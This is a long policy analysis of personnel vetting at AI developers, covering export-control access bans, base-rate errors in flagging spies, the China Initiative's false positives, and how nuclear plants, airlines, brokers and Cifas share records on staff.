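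On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed something much closer to a general bar. It told Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees in the United States, from two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Five senators described what followed in their *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026). The order took effect immediately, and because Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, it switched off both models for everyone within hours. Some trusted partners got Mythos 5 back on 26 June, and the department lifted the controls on 30 June.

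The department did not disclose its security concern at the time. The senators mention a narrow "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards, and no public account points to misconduct by an employee. Vetting therefore made no difference, and a foreign researcher whom Anthropic had investigated thoroughly lost access along with everyone else. The senators asked the administration how it would avoid cutting off foreign employees who pose no security risk, and whether it planned to use export controls again against foreign nationals inside the country.

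Developers' worries go beyond one letter. Just Security cites a report by The Information, a technology news outlet, that officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees of American labs from the most advanced models, until the industry objected. If the government revives that idea, a developer with a credible vetting system could at least propose an alternative.

### What government could add

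In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued a week before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump gave the defence and energy departments and the intelligence agencies 120 days to form partnerships with "willing" companies to secure the most advanced AI. He said the partnerships might include "assisting with personnel vetting", but did not specify which staff the agencies would check, who would make the decision, or how a rejected employee might challenge it.

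The deadline passed in early October. Two months later, no agency or developer appears to have announced a partnership that covers vetting, although one could exist in private. Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) noted in July that the White House had no dedicated counter-intelligence framework for AI like the one it had ordered for quantum technology.

Government help could be valuable because agencies can see records that companies cannot. Walsh and colleagues list seven categories that continuous vetting covers: terrorism, foreign travel, suspicious financial activity, criminal activity, credit, public records, and agency-specific information. A private employer can buy some of this information, such as credit reports, but cannot search the government's travel records or the reports that banks file on suspicious payments.

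Intelligence agencies may also hold secret information, from informants or intercepted messages, about whom a foreign service is trying to recruit. That information could expose a trained agent with a clean history, whom commercial checks are least likely to find. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told a House committee that no private company can match what hostile states can use against it. Feith's *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age* calls on the government to give AI labs classified warnings and support with vetting and investigations. In return, the labs would have to meet serious standards.

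People who work on AI security see vetting as worth doing, but not most urgent. Gekker and colleagues drew on the views of more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research to list priorities for public-private cooperation. The list included vetting for sensitive AI work, but participants did not rate it among the ten most important priorities. They ranked sharing information about threats and incidents second.

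Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing and audits to AI developers, and Irregular's researchers helped design the interviews and workshop. A fourth co-founded a company that monitors AI agents. RAND, the research institute where several other authors work, gave its reviewers a full account of these commercial interests and asked them to look for bias. Neither company's disclosed business is vetting staff, so the conflict of interest is more relevant to the paper's support for testing and audits than to its recommendations about personnel.

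An agency that helps with vetting has to decide how much to tell the developer. Just Security suggests that the agency could keep the intelligence to itself and return only a recommendation about access. Suppose a developer wants to put an engineer on the team that handles model weights. It sends the engineer's details to an agency, which finds an informant's report that the engineer has met several times with a foreign intelligence officer posing as an academic. The agency recommends against giving the engineer access, without explaining why.

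This arrangement protects the informant. It may also spare the developer some legal difficulty, because the developer never holds the sensitive report. Tom Lyons, the former CIA officer, told the Senate that California's disclosure law can deter companies from checking for foreign influence, because candidates have a right to see certain reports about them.

But the engineer may have thought the academic was genuine, and now has no chance to explain. The developer cannot judge how strong the report is, or whether it concerns another person with the same name. Walsh and colleagues point out that one agency may accept a risk that another would refuse, and a bare recommendation does not show how much risk the agency was willing to accept. The developer could ignore the advice, but few security chiefs would, since they would have no defence if the engineer later stole the weights.

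A favourable answer is also easy to misread. It might mean that the agency investigated the person and found them trustworthy, or only that it had no records on them, which is likely for someone who recently arrived from abroad. An agency secretly watching a suspected spy might prefer not to reveal its suspicions, because a sudden refusal would warn the suspect.

### How Britain does it

Britain keeps advice to companies separate from government vetting. NPSA publishes guidance for employers and encourages them to assess the risk of each role and screen people accordingly. This amounts to graduated vetting, and any AI developer in Britain can adopt it without government approval.

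National security vetting is a government service for people who need access to sensitive government information or sites. A government body or an approved contractor has to sponsor them, so they cannot apply on their own. For the Security Check clearance, officials examine criminal and financial records and search the files of MI5, the domestic security service. For Developed Vetting, which is more intensive, officials also interview the person at length about their private life and question people who know them.

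Google DeepMind, which is based in London, can therefore follow NPSA's advice, but it cannot have researchers checked against MI5's files just because they handle valuable model weights. Even with a sponsor, many researchers would struggle to qualify, because officials normally expect about five years' residence in Britain for a Security Check and ten for Developed Vetting.

British vetting already works rather like the recommendation-only model, since a private employer normally learns the outcome but not the contents of MI5's files. Existing staff who lose a clearance can appeal internally and then to an independent panel, though job applicants generally cannot. The American proposal leaves open whether staff would have this safeguard.

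### Recruitment, delay and dependence

Heavier vetting could drive away the people developers most want to hire. Just Security cites an estimate that about 70 per cent of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad. China is also recruiting researchers, including some with no ties to the country. A researcher who expects months of questions about their relatives may well take a job elsewhere, without the developer knowing what it lost. Graduated vetting reduces this risk if few people are placed in the upper levels and no one is placed there because of nationality alone.

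Vetting also takes time, in an industry where companies lead their rivals by months. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that the leading companies cannot sacrifice speed for security. The usual compromise is to let people start before the checks are complete. American agencies sometimes grant interim clearances, and Thiergart and colleagues would allow provisional access with extra controls. That seems sensible for most jobs, but much less so for a job in which one afternoon's access is enough to copy a model's weights.

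Developers cannot easily limit their dependence on government when vetting staff for the most sensitive posts. The SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening* describes two options. A formal partnership with government would give the strongest assurance but might need new legislation. Developers could instead apply the sensitivity levels themselves, but they would know less about the people they were clearing.

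A developer that took the first route would need the continuing goodwill of agencies that are also its customers and sometimes its opponents. Trump offered help with vetting in the same memorandum in which he told agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against his AI policies. If an agency in such a dispute took six months to clear a developer's key engineers, or advised against several without explanation, the developer could not tell whether the reason was caution, a backlog or retaliation.

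## How often would vetting flag the wrong person?

Vetting can mistakenly clear someone who works for a foreign state, or it can flag a harmless person (a false positive). Foreign agents are presumably rare among AI developers' staff. If they are, most of the people flagged will be harmless, even if the vetting is fairly accurate.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer has 5,000 staff and five of them are foreign agents. Its check flags 80 per cent of agents and wrongly flags 3 per cent of everyone else. (All these numbers are invented.)

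The check flags four of the five agents and 3 per cent of the other 4,995 people, which is about 150. So only about one in 40 of the people it flags is an agent. A manager who knows that the check catches 80 per cent of agents might wrongly assume that anyone it flags is probably guilty.

The chance that a flagged person is an agent depends heavily on the base rate, the share of staff who are agents. With one agent on the staff instead of five, about 0.5 per cent of the people flagged would be agents. With 50, it would be about 21 per cent. Nobody knows how many agents work at any AI developer, so a security team could not calculate this chance even if it knew the check's error rates exactly.

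Now suppose the developer consults a second source with the same error rates, and acts only when both sources flag someone. Suppose also that the sources are independent, so a mistake by one doesn't make a mistake by the other more likely. On average, the second source also flags 3.2 of the four agents and 4.5 of the 150 harmless people flagged by the first. About 42 per cent of the people flagged twice are agents, compared with about 2.6 per cent of those flagged by the first source. But the developer now misses 1.8 agents on average instead of one.

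### When the second source repeats the first

A shared registry seems to offer this improvement, because it would pool records from several firms. But the firms may not be independent.

One developer might file a report that an engineer opened files without a good reason. A second developer might read the report, decline to hire the engineer, and file its own record of a "security concern". A third developer would then find records from two companies, even though only the first saw the engineer do anything.

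If the second source always repeats the first, requiring flags from both changes nothing. The developer still flags four agents and about 150 harmless people, but a manager who thinks the sources are independent will believe that 42 per cent of those flagged are agents. Even if the second source copies the first in only one case out of ten and judges independently in the rest, both sources flag about 19 harmless people instead of 4.5, and only 15 per cent of the people flagged by both are agents. If it copies half the time, the share is below 5 per cent.

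Two sources can also make the same mistake without copying each other. Investigators at different firms who have never spoken may both flag an engineer because she visits her parents in Shanghai every year. The main statistical danger of a registry with several contributors is that the number of records grows faster than the amount of evidence. A reader could correct for this only if each record included who saw what, and when.

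### The polygraph study

*The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a National Research Council review of whether American agencies should use lie detectors to screen staff, contains the best-known version of this arithmetic. Its committee imagined 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, and assumed a more accurate test than the research supported. If examiners set the test to catch eight of the ten spies, 1,598 loyal employees would also fail. If they set it to fail only 39 loyal employees, they would miss eight spies.

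The committee concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough for agencies to rely on when screening employees. It accepted that the test might deter some spies and prompt some confessions, partly because people believe it works. But it advised agencies that use the polygraph to treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate further, never as grounds for action against the employee. It also warned that too much faith in the test could lead agencies to relax other precautions.

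Background vetting might do better or worse than the polygraph. The invented check above assumes greater accuracy than the committee's test, wrongly flagging 3 per cent of harmless people rather than 16 per cent for the same catch rate. The committee also considered combining the polygraph with other kinds of screening. It saw good theoretical reasons to expect better detection, but found no serious studies. The arithmetic behind the jump from 3 to 42 per cent is therefore sound, but nobody has shown that combining checks works this well on real spies.

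### How well does a person's background predict spying?

Employers have no well-tested list of facts that predict who will turn against them, as Martin and Mercer concede. The National Research Council committee questioned whether past drug use, for example, predicts espionage. The evidence is better in finance, where advisers with a record of misconduct are more likely than their colleagues to commit misconduct later. But ordinary misconduct is far more common than spying and therefore much easier to study.

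Birthplace is one of the few factors that have been quantified. *Espionage, Espionage-Related Crimes, and Immigration* (Nowrasteh, 2021), published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, covers 1,485 people identified as spies on American soil between 1990 and 2019, using a broad definition that includes illegal arms exports. The share of people on the list who were born in China was about 16 times their share of the population.

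Even so, only about one in 400,000 Chinese-born people in the country was identified as a spy in an average year. Engineers at an AI developer have access to more that is worth stealing, so their rate is probably higher. But a rate a hundred times higher would still be only about one in 4,000 a year.

Screening by birthplace or ancestry would also miss many spies. Of the 276 people on the list who spied for China, 99 were not ethnically Chinese, and 58 were white Americans born in the United States. Americans of Chinese ancestry were slightly under-represented among native-born spies. The list leaves out everyone who escaped detection, and Nowrasteh warns that the government finds the spies it looks for. Investigating more Chinese-born people would by itself raise the share of Chinese-born spies on the list.

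Suppose 1,000 of the 5,000 staff in the worked example were born in China, and three of the five agents are among them. A developer that flagged all 1,000 would find three agents, miss two, and cast suspicion on 997 harmless people.

### Who would the false positives be?

Most checks for state-linked risk look at foreign travel, family abroad and contacts with foreign institutions. Immigrants make up much of the field (Just Security estimates 70 per cent of leading researchers), so the harmless people these checks flag will mostly be immigrants. When Meta announced its Superintelligence Lab in 2025, all 11 researchers it named as recruits were immigrants and seven were born in China, according to a New York Times report carried by The Star, *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025).

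The closest thing to a large test of such suspicion is the China Initiative, which the US Justice Department launched in 2018 to stop Chinese economic espionage. Many of its academic cases accused scientists of failing to disclose Chinese jobs or funding on grant forms, rather than of spying.

By September 2021 the Justice Department had prosecuted 12 people at academic institutions and convicted four, according to department figures in the *Los Angeles Times* article *Why Trump’s anti-spy ‘China Initiative’ is unraveling* (2021). The FBI's director had told Congress that April that the bureau had about 2,000 open cases of economic espionage linked to the Chinese government. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) reports more academic cases than the department did, with about 150 academic scientists openly investigated and two dozen charged.

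Many of the Justice Department's charges under the China Initiative failed. On one day in July 2021, the department dropped cases against five Chinese researchers, including a doctoral candidate in AI, who had been accused of hiding military ties (Axios, *DOJ drops cases against 5 Chinese researchers*, 2021). Robitzski reports in *Department of Justice Ends Controversial China Initiative* that a jury convicted Franklin Tao, a chemical engineer in Kansas, on four counts and a judge then reversed three of them. An appeals court overturned the fourth in 2024.

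Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at MIT, spent a year under indictment while his research group dispersed. CBS News' *Justice Department drops China spy initiative as past target speaks out* reports that an Energy Department official then told prosecutors Chen had never been required to disclose the affiliations he was accused of hiding. Prosecutors dropped the case two weeks later. That does not prove he was innocent, but his case looks like a clear false positive. Neither an FBI investigation nor a grand jury prevented it, and a company's security team would have much less to work with than they did.

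*Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions* (Kao and Tadepalli, 2026) cites a count by journalists of China Initiative cases, in which 88 per cent of defendants were of Chinese heritage. The Justice Department denied bias, and Attorney General Merrick Garland told lawmakers, "We never investigate or prosecute based on ethnic identity". When the department ended the initiative in February 2022, Matthew Olsen, who ran its national security division, said in *Countering Nation-State Threats* (Olsen, 2022) that "genuine national security concerns" had driven the cases. But he also said that grouping them under one country's name had created a "harmful perception" that the department applied a lower standard to people with ties to China.

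Senator Chuck Grassley (2022) objected to the decision, pointing out that the department had alleged conduct that would benefit the Chinese state in 80 per cent of its economic espionage prosecutions. That is a good reason to concentrate on China's intelligence services, but it is very weak evidence that a particular Chinese engineer is a spy, because most spies could work for China even if very few Chinese people spy.

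### Do researchers leave?

Fear of investigation spread far beyond the people the government accused. Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022. Of these, 72 per cent did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61 per cent had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had held federal grants, 45 per cent wanted to avoid applying for them, mostly for fear of legal trouble over a mistake on a form. Xie and colleagues warn that the survey probably exaggerates the effect because the scientists chose whether to take part.

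In 2018 the National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research, began asking universities about undisclosed foreign support. A second study, *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024), compared about 35,000 American life scientists who had worked with colleagues in China with 78,000 who had worked with colleagues in other countries. After the investigations began, citations to the first group's new work fell by about 10 per cent relative to the second's. The known investigations involved only 214 scientists, so nearly all of those affected had never been accused of anything. The decline began in 2019, before the pandemic, but the pandemic makes the size of the effect uncertain.

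Thinking about leaving is very different from doing it. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) followed 100 leading AI researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions and ten had left for China. *In the race to attract the world's smartest minds, China is gaining* (McCarthy, Jiang and Xiong, 2025) reports that at least 85 scientists, across all fields, had moved from the United States to full-time posts in China since the start of 2024. That is a small number for all of American science, though some of them are eminent.

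The larger change is among people who never come. InfoCom's *Η Κίνα ξεπερνά τις ΗΠΑ στην απασχόληση κορυφαίων ερευνητών AI* (2026) reports a study by Damien Ma and Yang Binyi of Carnegie China of 10,280 authors at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. They found that 41 per cent worked in China and 34 per cent in the United States, compared with 27 per cent in China and 46 per cent in the United States in 2022. Of the researchers who took their first degree in China, 69 per cent now work there, up from 57 per cent.

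Better jobs and pay in China explain part of this, and American visa barriers probably explain more. No study isolates the effect of vetting by employers. Chinese-educated researchers make up a larger share of AI researchers in the United States than three years earlier, although IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* cautions that the data may not yet reflect recent visa limits. A developer worried about the side effects of vetting should therefore watch who stops applying as well as who resigns.

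### What if a missed agent costs far more?

Someone responsible for protecting model weights could accept all of this and still want strict vetting, because wrongly delaying 150 people is a nuisance, while one successful theft might ruin the company.

Some thefts have been that bad. Lyons told the Senate about American Superconductor, which made control software for wind turbines. Its largest customer, a Chinese firm, recruited an American Superconductor employee to hand over the source code and then stopped paying its bills. American Superconductor lost more than $1 billion in market value and over two-thirds of its staff. Micron, a maker of memory chips, estimated its losses from another theft at up to $8.75 billion.

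Kao and Tadepalli looked for the same pattern in 164 cases of espionage against American firms, including hacking and theft by insiders. Within five years, the victims' revenue and research spending fell by about 40 per cent relative to other firms in the same industry. Firms where the theft failed showed no such decline, which suggests that the thefts caused the damage. The study covers only cases that became public, and the revenue losses were concentrated in industries that spend relatively little on research, where stolen technology stays valuable for longer. AI developers spend heavily on research and replace their models quickly, so the average loss may not predict theirs well.

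Whether a high cost justifies strict vetting depends on what the developer does to the people it flags. The table varies the cost of each false positive in the worked example. These costs are also invented.

| What happens to each harmless person flagged | Cost to the developer for all 150 | Acting on one flag pays if an agent would cost more than | Acting on one flag beats waiting for two if an agent would cost more than |
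|---|---|---|---|
| A few weeks' delay ($20,000) | $3 million | $0.75 million | $3.6 million |
| A long delay, and some withdraw ($500,000) | $75 million | $19 million | $91 million |
| Rejection of a leading researcher ($5 million) | $750 million | $190 million | $910 million |

The third column is the cost of the false positives divided by the four agents caught. The last column compares the two policies. Waiting for a second, independent flag spares about 145 harmless people but lets 0.8 more agents through, so it is the better policy unless missing an agent does more than about 180 times as much harm as a false positive.

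If an agent has a one in ten chance of causing a $1 billion loss, the expected cost is $100 million. At that cost, the developer should delay anyone with a single flag while it investigates, because a delay costs little. It should not reject leading researchers on a single flag, because rejecting them would cost more than the agents would. If the expected cost were $1 billion, even rejecting leading researchers on a single flag would be worthwhile.

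This calculation covers only the developer's costs. A stolen model could help a foreign state attack other people, which is a reason to be stricter. But rejection also harms researchers in ways that don't appear in the company's accounts, and discrimination law may forbid some rejections regardless of the calculation's result. A shared registry would multiply the harm to researchers if several developers acted on the same mistaken record.

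## How do other industries share records on staff?

Several industries already accept the risk that one employer's mistake about a person will be passed on to the next employer. American nuclear plants, airlines and stockbrokers share records on staff under federal oversight. In Britain, banks and other employers report dishonest staff to Cifas, a non-profit fraud-prevention body. Aid agencies warn one another about sexual misconduct through the Misconduct Disclosure Scheme, in which each employer asks a candidate's previous employers directly, so there is no central store of records.

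| Scheme | Who files | What triggers a record | Proof needed | Who may look | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plants | Plant operators and approved contractors | An application for access, and its outcome | A plant official's judgement | Other plants and the regulator | At least five years after a denial |
| Pilots | Airlines, other operators and the aviation regulator | Tests, training, discipline, leaving a job | A final decision that nobody has overturned | Employers the pilot has authorised | The pilot's lifetime |
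| Brokers | Brokerage firms | Every departure, and certain complaints | An allegation can be enough | Firms and regulators; the public sees much of it | Usually ten years after leaving the industry, for the public |
| Cifas | Member employers | Dishonesty by staff or applicants | Evidence fit to take to the police | Other members | Up to six years |
| Aid agencies | Nobody; past employers answer questions | A request from a hiring agency | Normally a finding of misconduct | The agency that asked | Questions cover the past five years |

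### Nuclear plants

The nuclear industry's scheme is the closest precedent for AI developers because it screens for people who might commit sabotage. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rule *Personnel access authorization requirements for nuclear power plants* (10 CFR 73.56) requires plants to have "high assurance" that the people they let in are trustworthy and reliable. It covers anyone who may walk unescorted through a plant's protected area and anyone who could endanger the plant by computer, including remotely.

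Each American nuclear plant makes its own decisions about access and shares the results with other plants through the Personnel Access Data System (PADS). All 104 plants were using it in 2010, according to *Nuclear Measurement plays an important role in Nuclear Power Plant staffing* (2010), a note from Areva, which ran the database at the time.

Most of the records that nuclear plants share are about people who have done nothing wrong. Plants periodically shut down for refuelling and repairs, which requires many extra workers. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Oversight of the Access Authorization Program* (2010) describes how these workers often go straight from one plant's shutdown to the next. PADS saves each plant from repeating checks that another has just finished. It lists people who passed as well as people who failed, so being listed carries no stigma.

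### One contractor, three plants

Suppose a welder makes his living from these shutdowns. At the first plant, he signs a consent form that also lets the plant share his information with others. He can refuse, but the plant can turn him down for that alone.

The plant then confirms his identity, sends his fingerprints to the FBI and reads his full credit history. It speaks to references outside his family, has a psychologist assess him and tests him for drugs. It also checks his last three years of employment, contacting every employer from the most recent year and the main ones from the two years before.

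Industry and NRC staff told the Inspector General's auditors that many former employers confirm only dates of employment, because they fear a lawsuit if they say more. If an employer has not answered within three business days, the plant records this and finds another source, such as a former colleague or even a pay slip. So a person who takes a job at a nuclear plant can leave an unresolved inquiry behind, as an AI engineer can, at least if the earlier job was outside the nuclear industry.

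A "reviewing official" at the plant weighs all of this and decides. No criminal offence disqualifies an applicant automatically, and applicants need not be American citizens, according to the NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Access Authorization*. A plant may not reject someone solely because of an arrest more than a year old whose outcome it does not know. The test is whether the accumulated information supports a finding that the person is trustworthy and reliable. The rule sets no numerical standard of proof, which leaves the official a good deal of discretion.

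The welder passes, and his PADS entry shows when the plant completed each check and who holds the supporting papers, along with his height, eye colour and other identifying details. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Nuclear Power Plant Access Authorization Program* (2014), the industry's guideline, lists these fields. Another plant can see from the entry that he took a psychological assessment, and when, but would have to get the file from the first plant.

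Vetting continues while a person works at the plant. He must report any arrest, and his colleagues must report worrying behaviour. A supervisor reviews him every year. The plant repeats the credit and criminal checks at least every five years, or every three for people in certain critical jobs, such as network administrators.

When the shutdown ends, the first plant ends the worker's access on good terms, and two weeks later he starts at a second. Because the gap is no more than 30 days, the second plant needs only his consent, an updated personal history and proof of identity. If the gap were longer, but no more than a year, the plant would also have to check what he had done during it, though it could let him in first and finish the check within five business days. After more than a year he would need another psychological assessment, and after three years he would have to start the whole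 process again.

Then the police arrest him for theft and he tells nobody at work. A colleague hears about it and reports him. The reviewing official withdraws his access while investigating, and the plant records an "administrative withdrawal" in the shared system.

This kind of entry protects people when a suspicion proves unfounded. Plants may not describe it to anyone as a denial. If the outstanding check is resolved in the person's favor, the plant must immediately remove anything that links them to the withdrawal.

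The guideline also covers applicants who leave before an official has judged potentially disqualifying information about them. The plant enters a marker in PADS naming the company that holds the information, so a later employer can see that the matter is unresolved and whom to ask. The AI developer hiring the engineer in the middle of an inquiry had no way to learn either of these things.

The welder stays until the review ends, and the decision goes against him. Under the rule, failing to report an arrest is enough to end someone's access, so the official does not have to establish whether he stole anything. The second plant records the date it ended his access unfavourably and which company holds the file. If he has access anywhere else, the plant must tell the reviewing official there on the day it discovers the information.

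A month later he applies for work at a third plant. Its staff look him up and find that he has access-denied status. He cannot enter the protected area even as an escorted visitor, and plants enforce this by checking visitors against the database at least once a day. With his signed release, the third plant asks the second for details, and the second has to supply them.

The third plant can still accept him if it puts him through the whole initial screening and concludes that he is trustworthy, or if the second plant reverses its decision. In practice, a plant with other welders to choose from has little reason to do the extra work or risk the blame if something goes wrong, so the third plant turns him down after reading his file.

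He now has two denials from one unreported arrest. PADS at least makes the duplication traceable. Each entry lists who holds the file, so a fourth plant that requested both files would find the same arrest in each.

### How the welder can answer

The second plant must tell him the grounds for its decision and, if he asks in writing, give him the information behind it. It may black out the names of its sources. He can submit evidence and have managers reconsider the case. The Nuclear Energy Institute requires these managers to be at least as senior as the person who made the decision and to come from outside the departments that run the screening. His access stays blocked during their review.

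The NRC does not routinely review a plant's decisions about whom to trust, but it will look into a complaint that the plant failed to offer a fair process.

Because the welder lost access he already had, the industry guideline lets him contest the decision once more, before a three-person panel. He chooses one member and the plant chooses another. The third is an independent reviewer, either agreed on by both sides or selected by the Nuclear Energy Institute after it meets labour representatives. The panel decides by majority, and the plant must accept the result unless doing so would break the regulator's rules.

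The welder pays half the cost and cannot cross-examine witnesses. If he wins, the plant has to correct the shared record. The panel does not hear cases about drugs or medical fitness, or denials based on a felony conviction. People whom a plant rejects when they first apply cannot use the panel.

If he loses, the entry may stay on his record for a long time. The plant must keep its file for at least five years. Under the 2014 guideline, plants were also to make sure that others could identify anyone denied access since January 1997.

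### What nuclear screening missed

In March 2010 Yemeni authorities arrested Sharif Mobley, an American, as a suspected member of al-Qaeda. Between 2002 and 2008 he had worked as a labourer at six American nuclear plants, with unescorted access. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Office of the Inspector General investigated at the request of two members of Congress.

Mobley had spent most of that time, 76 weeks, at the neighbouring Salem and Hope Creek plants in New Jersey. During one of his nuclear jobs he had told colleagues, "We are brothers in the union but if a Holy War comes, look out." Someone had also seen a picture of a mushroom cloud on a website he was viewing. A colleague who had known him since 2002 knew all this, but it came out only when the industry investigated after his arrest.

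PADS could not have helped, because no plant had anything to put in it. NRC managers said there was no evidence that Mobley had become radical before his last job at Salem and Hope Creek, so earlier plants may have been right to pass him. The failure was in getting a colleague to speak up. The training may be one reason. According to the auditors' published account, inspectors said it was essentially about spotting people who abuse drink or drugs.

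It is also unclear what a plant should have done with the remarks, since a joke in poor taste can sound the same as a sincere threat. Mobley had no access to computer systems or sensitive security information, and no public account suggests that he harmed a plant.

The audit also found a weakness in supervision. NRC inspectors had no direct access to PADS and had to ask plants to run searches for them. One described looking over an employee's shoulder at the screen. An inspector working this way sees only what the plant chooses to look up and cannot search for patterns across the industry. The auditors recommended giving inspectors direct access.

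### Pilots

Congress first made airlines share pilots' records after a series of crashes. The Federal Aviation Administration's *Pilot Records Database* (2021), the rule that set up today's system, cites seven accidents between 1987 and 1994. Investigators found that the pilots had histories of poor training or impaired judgement, which their employers had not looked into. From 1997, an airline had to ask each applicant's employers of the past five years for records, and they exchanged paper forms by post and fax.

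In February 2009 a Colgan Air flight crashed into a house near Buffalo, New York, killing all 49 people on board and one on the ground. Investigators blamed the captain's wrong reaction to a stall warning. He had failed official flying tests in 1991 and 2002, and a check at Colgan in 2007. The law at the time did not require airlines to ask the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the regulator, about failed tests.

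Congress ordered a central database of pilot records in 2010, but the FAA missed a later deadline of April 2017. In February 2019 an Atlas Air cargo jet crashed in Texas, killing three people. Investigators listed the missing database as a contributing factor because the airline industry had failed to pick up the first officer's weaknesses. The database did not fully replace the paper system until September 2024.

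The main strength of the FAA's Pilot Records Database is that its evidence comes from several sources. The FAA enters licences, failed tests, accidents, proven violations and positive drug tests. Employers enter training results, disciplinary action and the reason a pilot left. The pilot confirms a list of jobs from the past five years, which a hiring airline compares with the employers' entries to find gaps. The airline also searches official driving records, but enters only that it has searched them.

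An FAA examiner who fails a pilot has no dispute with the pilot's employer and has probably never read the employer's file. A failed FAA test and a poor training report from the employer are therefore more nearly independent evidence than two employers' opinions would be, although neither is perfect.

Airlines must file most records within 30 days, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Pilot Records Database*. They may report disciplinary action only when it is final, and must leave it out if an arbitrator, a court or an agreement with the pilot has established that the event never happened or was not the pilot's fault. If this is established later, they have ten days to correct the record. They also may not report what pilots disclose through approved voluntary safety programmes, because pilots would soon stop disclosing mistakes that a future employer could read about.

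An employer can open a pilot's record only if the pilot consents in writing, naming the employer and choosing how long the consent lasts. This stops airlines from browsing the records of rivals' staff. But pilots have little choice about consenting, because an airline may refuse to hire anyone who doesn't.

When a pilot reports a mistake, the FAA marks the entry as disputed. The employer that filed the entry must then correct it, or begin an investigation within 30 days. That employer also decides the dispute, so the pilot's protection depends heavily on whether a union procedure or a court can overturn the original discipline. If neither does, the record stays in the database until the pilot dies.

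Employers face very little legal risk when they file records on staff. The United States Code's *Airman certificates* (2023) lets an airline require applicants to sign a release that bars them from suing over the supply or use of their records, including for defamation, negligence or invasion of privacy. The law also overrides any state law that would penalise sharing the records. An employer loses this protection only if it both knew the information was false and kept it in breach of criminal law.

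This solves the problem the nuclear auditors found, that former employers disclose only dates of employment. The burden falls largely on the pilot, who may be unable to claim damages from an employer that was merely careless.

Nobody has shown how many crashes the database prevents. The Federal Aviation Administration estimated a net cost of about $67 million over ten years, but its summary describes the safety benefits without quantifying them. Fatal airline accidents are so rare in the United States that the effect of better hiring would take many years to show up in accident statistics.

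### Brokers

Stockbroking provides the best evidence on whether shared records work. American brokers must register with the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which the industry funds and a federal agency supervises. When a broker leaves a firm, the firm has 30 days to file a termination notice called Form U5 and give the broker a copy. The broker's next firm must read the notice.

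The firm states on the form why the broker left, whether the departure followed allegations of fraud, theft or a breach of investment rules, and whether the firm had an internal review under way. So an allegation can enter the register before anyone has proved it. FINRA publishes much of the register on a free website called BrokerCheck, but leaves out the entries about internal reviews.

In 2007 New York's highest court ruled that firms have absolute immunity from defamation claims over what they write on a broker's Form U5, even if it is malicious. Chaskie Rosenberg, a broker, had sued the insurer MetLife after it dismissed him and wrote on his form that he might have been an accessory to money laundering. Courts in many other states protect only statements made in good faith.

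Brokers can add comments to their records or ask arbitrators to order a change. They may need to, because a firm can have selfish reasons for what it writes. Departing brokers often try to take their clients with them, and a firm can make that harder by filing a damaging form. A firm that wants someone to leave quietly may instead be tempted to describe a dismissal as a resignation.

Egan, Matvos and Seru (2019), in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, used these records to follow every financial adviser registered in the United States between 2005 and 2015, about 1.2 million people. Their definition of misconduct included regulatory penalties, settled customer complaints and dismissals after allegations. About 7 per cent of advisers had a record of misconduct. Those advisers were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct, and about a third of them were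 repeat offenders.

A record is still a weak guide to what any one adviser will do next. About 0.6 per cent of advisers commit recorded misconduct in a given year, and the rate among advisers with records is five times that, or about 3 per cent. A firm that refused to hire 100 advisers with records would turn away about 97 who would have committed no misconduct that year, or none that was caught.

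Many firms hire financial advisers with records of misconduct. About half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44 per cent of those found another job in the industry within a year. The firms that hired them tended to have more misconduct among their existing staff. Egan, Matvos and Seru suggest that some firms specialise in customers who are unlikely to check. All of these firms could read the register, as could the public, so making records available does not ensure that employers act on them.

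Erasing records has drawbacks too. A broker can ask arbitrators to expunge a customer's complaint, for instance because it is false or concerns somebody else. *Deleting Misconduct* (Honigsberg and Jacob, 2021) covers 6,660 such requests made between 2007 and 2016. Brokers who had won an expungement were 3.3 times as likely as the average broker to commit misconduct later.

If arbitrators had erased only baseless complaints, we would expect these brokers to behave much like everyone else, so the result suggests that many of the complaints had some truth in them. We can't use it to judge any particular broker, and some were surely innocent. Arbitrators often heard only the broker's side, because a customer who has settled has little reason to come back and argue. FINRA tightened the procedure in 2023 and now requires panels to be unanimous.

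A process for contesting records can wrongly favor either the accuser or the accused. The accuser decides a pilot's complaint about a record under the pilots' scheme, whereas brokers could for years contest their records almost unopposed.

### Cifas

No British law compels employers to use Cifas's Insider Threat Database. Members agree by contract to follow its rules, which set a higher bar for reporting someone than Form U5 does. An employer doesn't need a conviction, but it must have reasonable grounds to believe that the person committed or attempted fraud or a similar offence, and evidence clear enough that it could confidently report the case to the police.

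The offences include stealing from the employer, lying on a job application, and unlawfully obtaining or disclosing commercial or personal data. The last could cover an engineer who copied confidential files, whatever the motive.

Employers must tell staff and applicants in advance that they use the Cifas database. People can ask Cifas for a copy of what it holds on them. To challenge an entry, they complain first to the employer that filed it and then to Cifas, which can order its removal. Other members are supposed to investigate a match and may not automatically reject someone because of it. These protections are the main difference between Cifas and the secret blacklist that British construction firms once kept.

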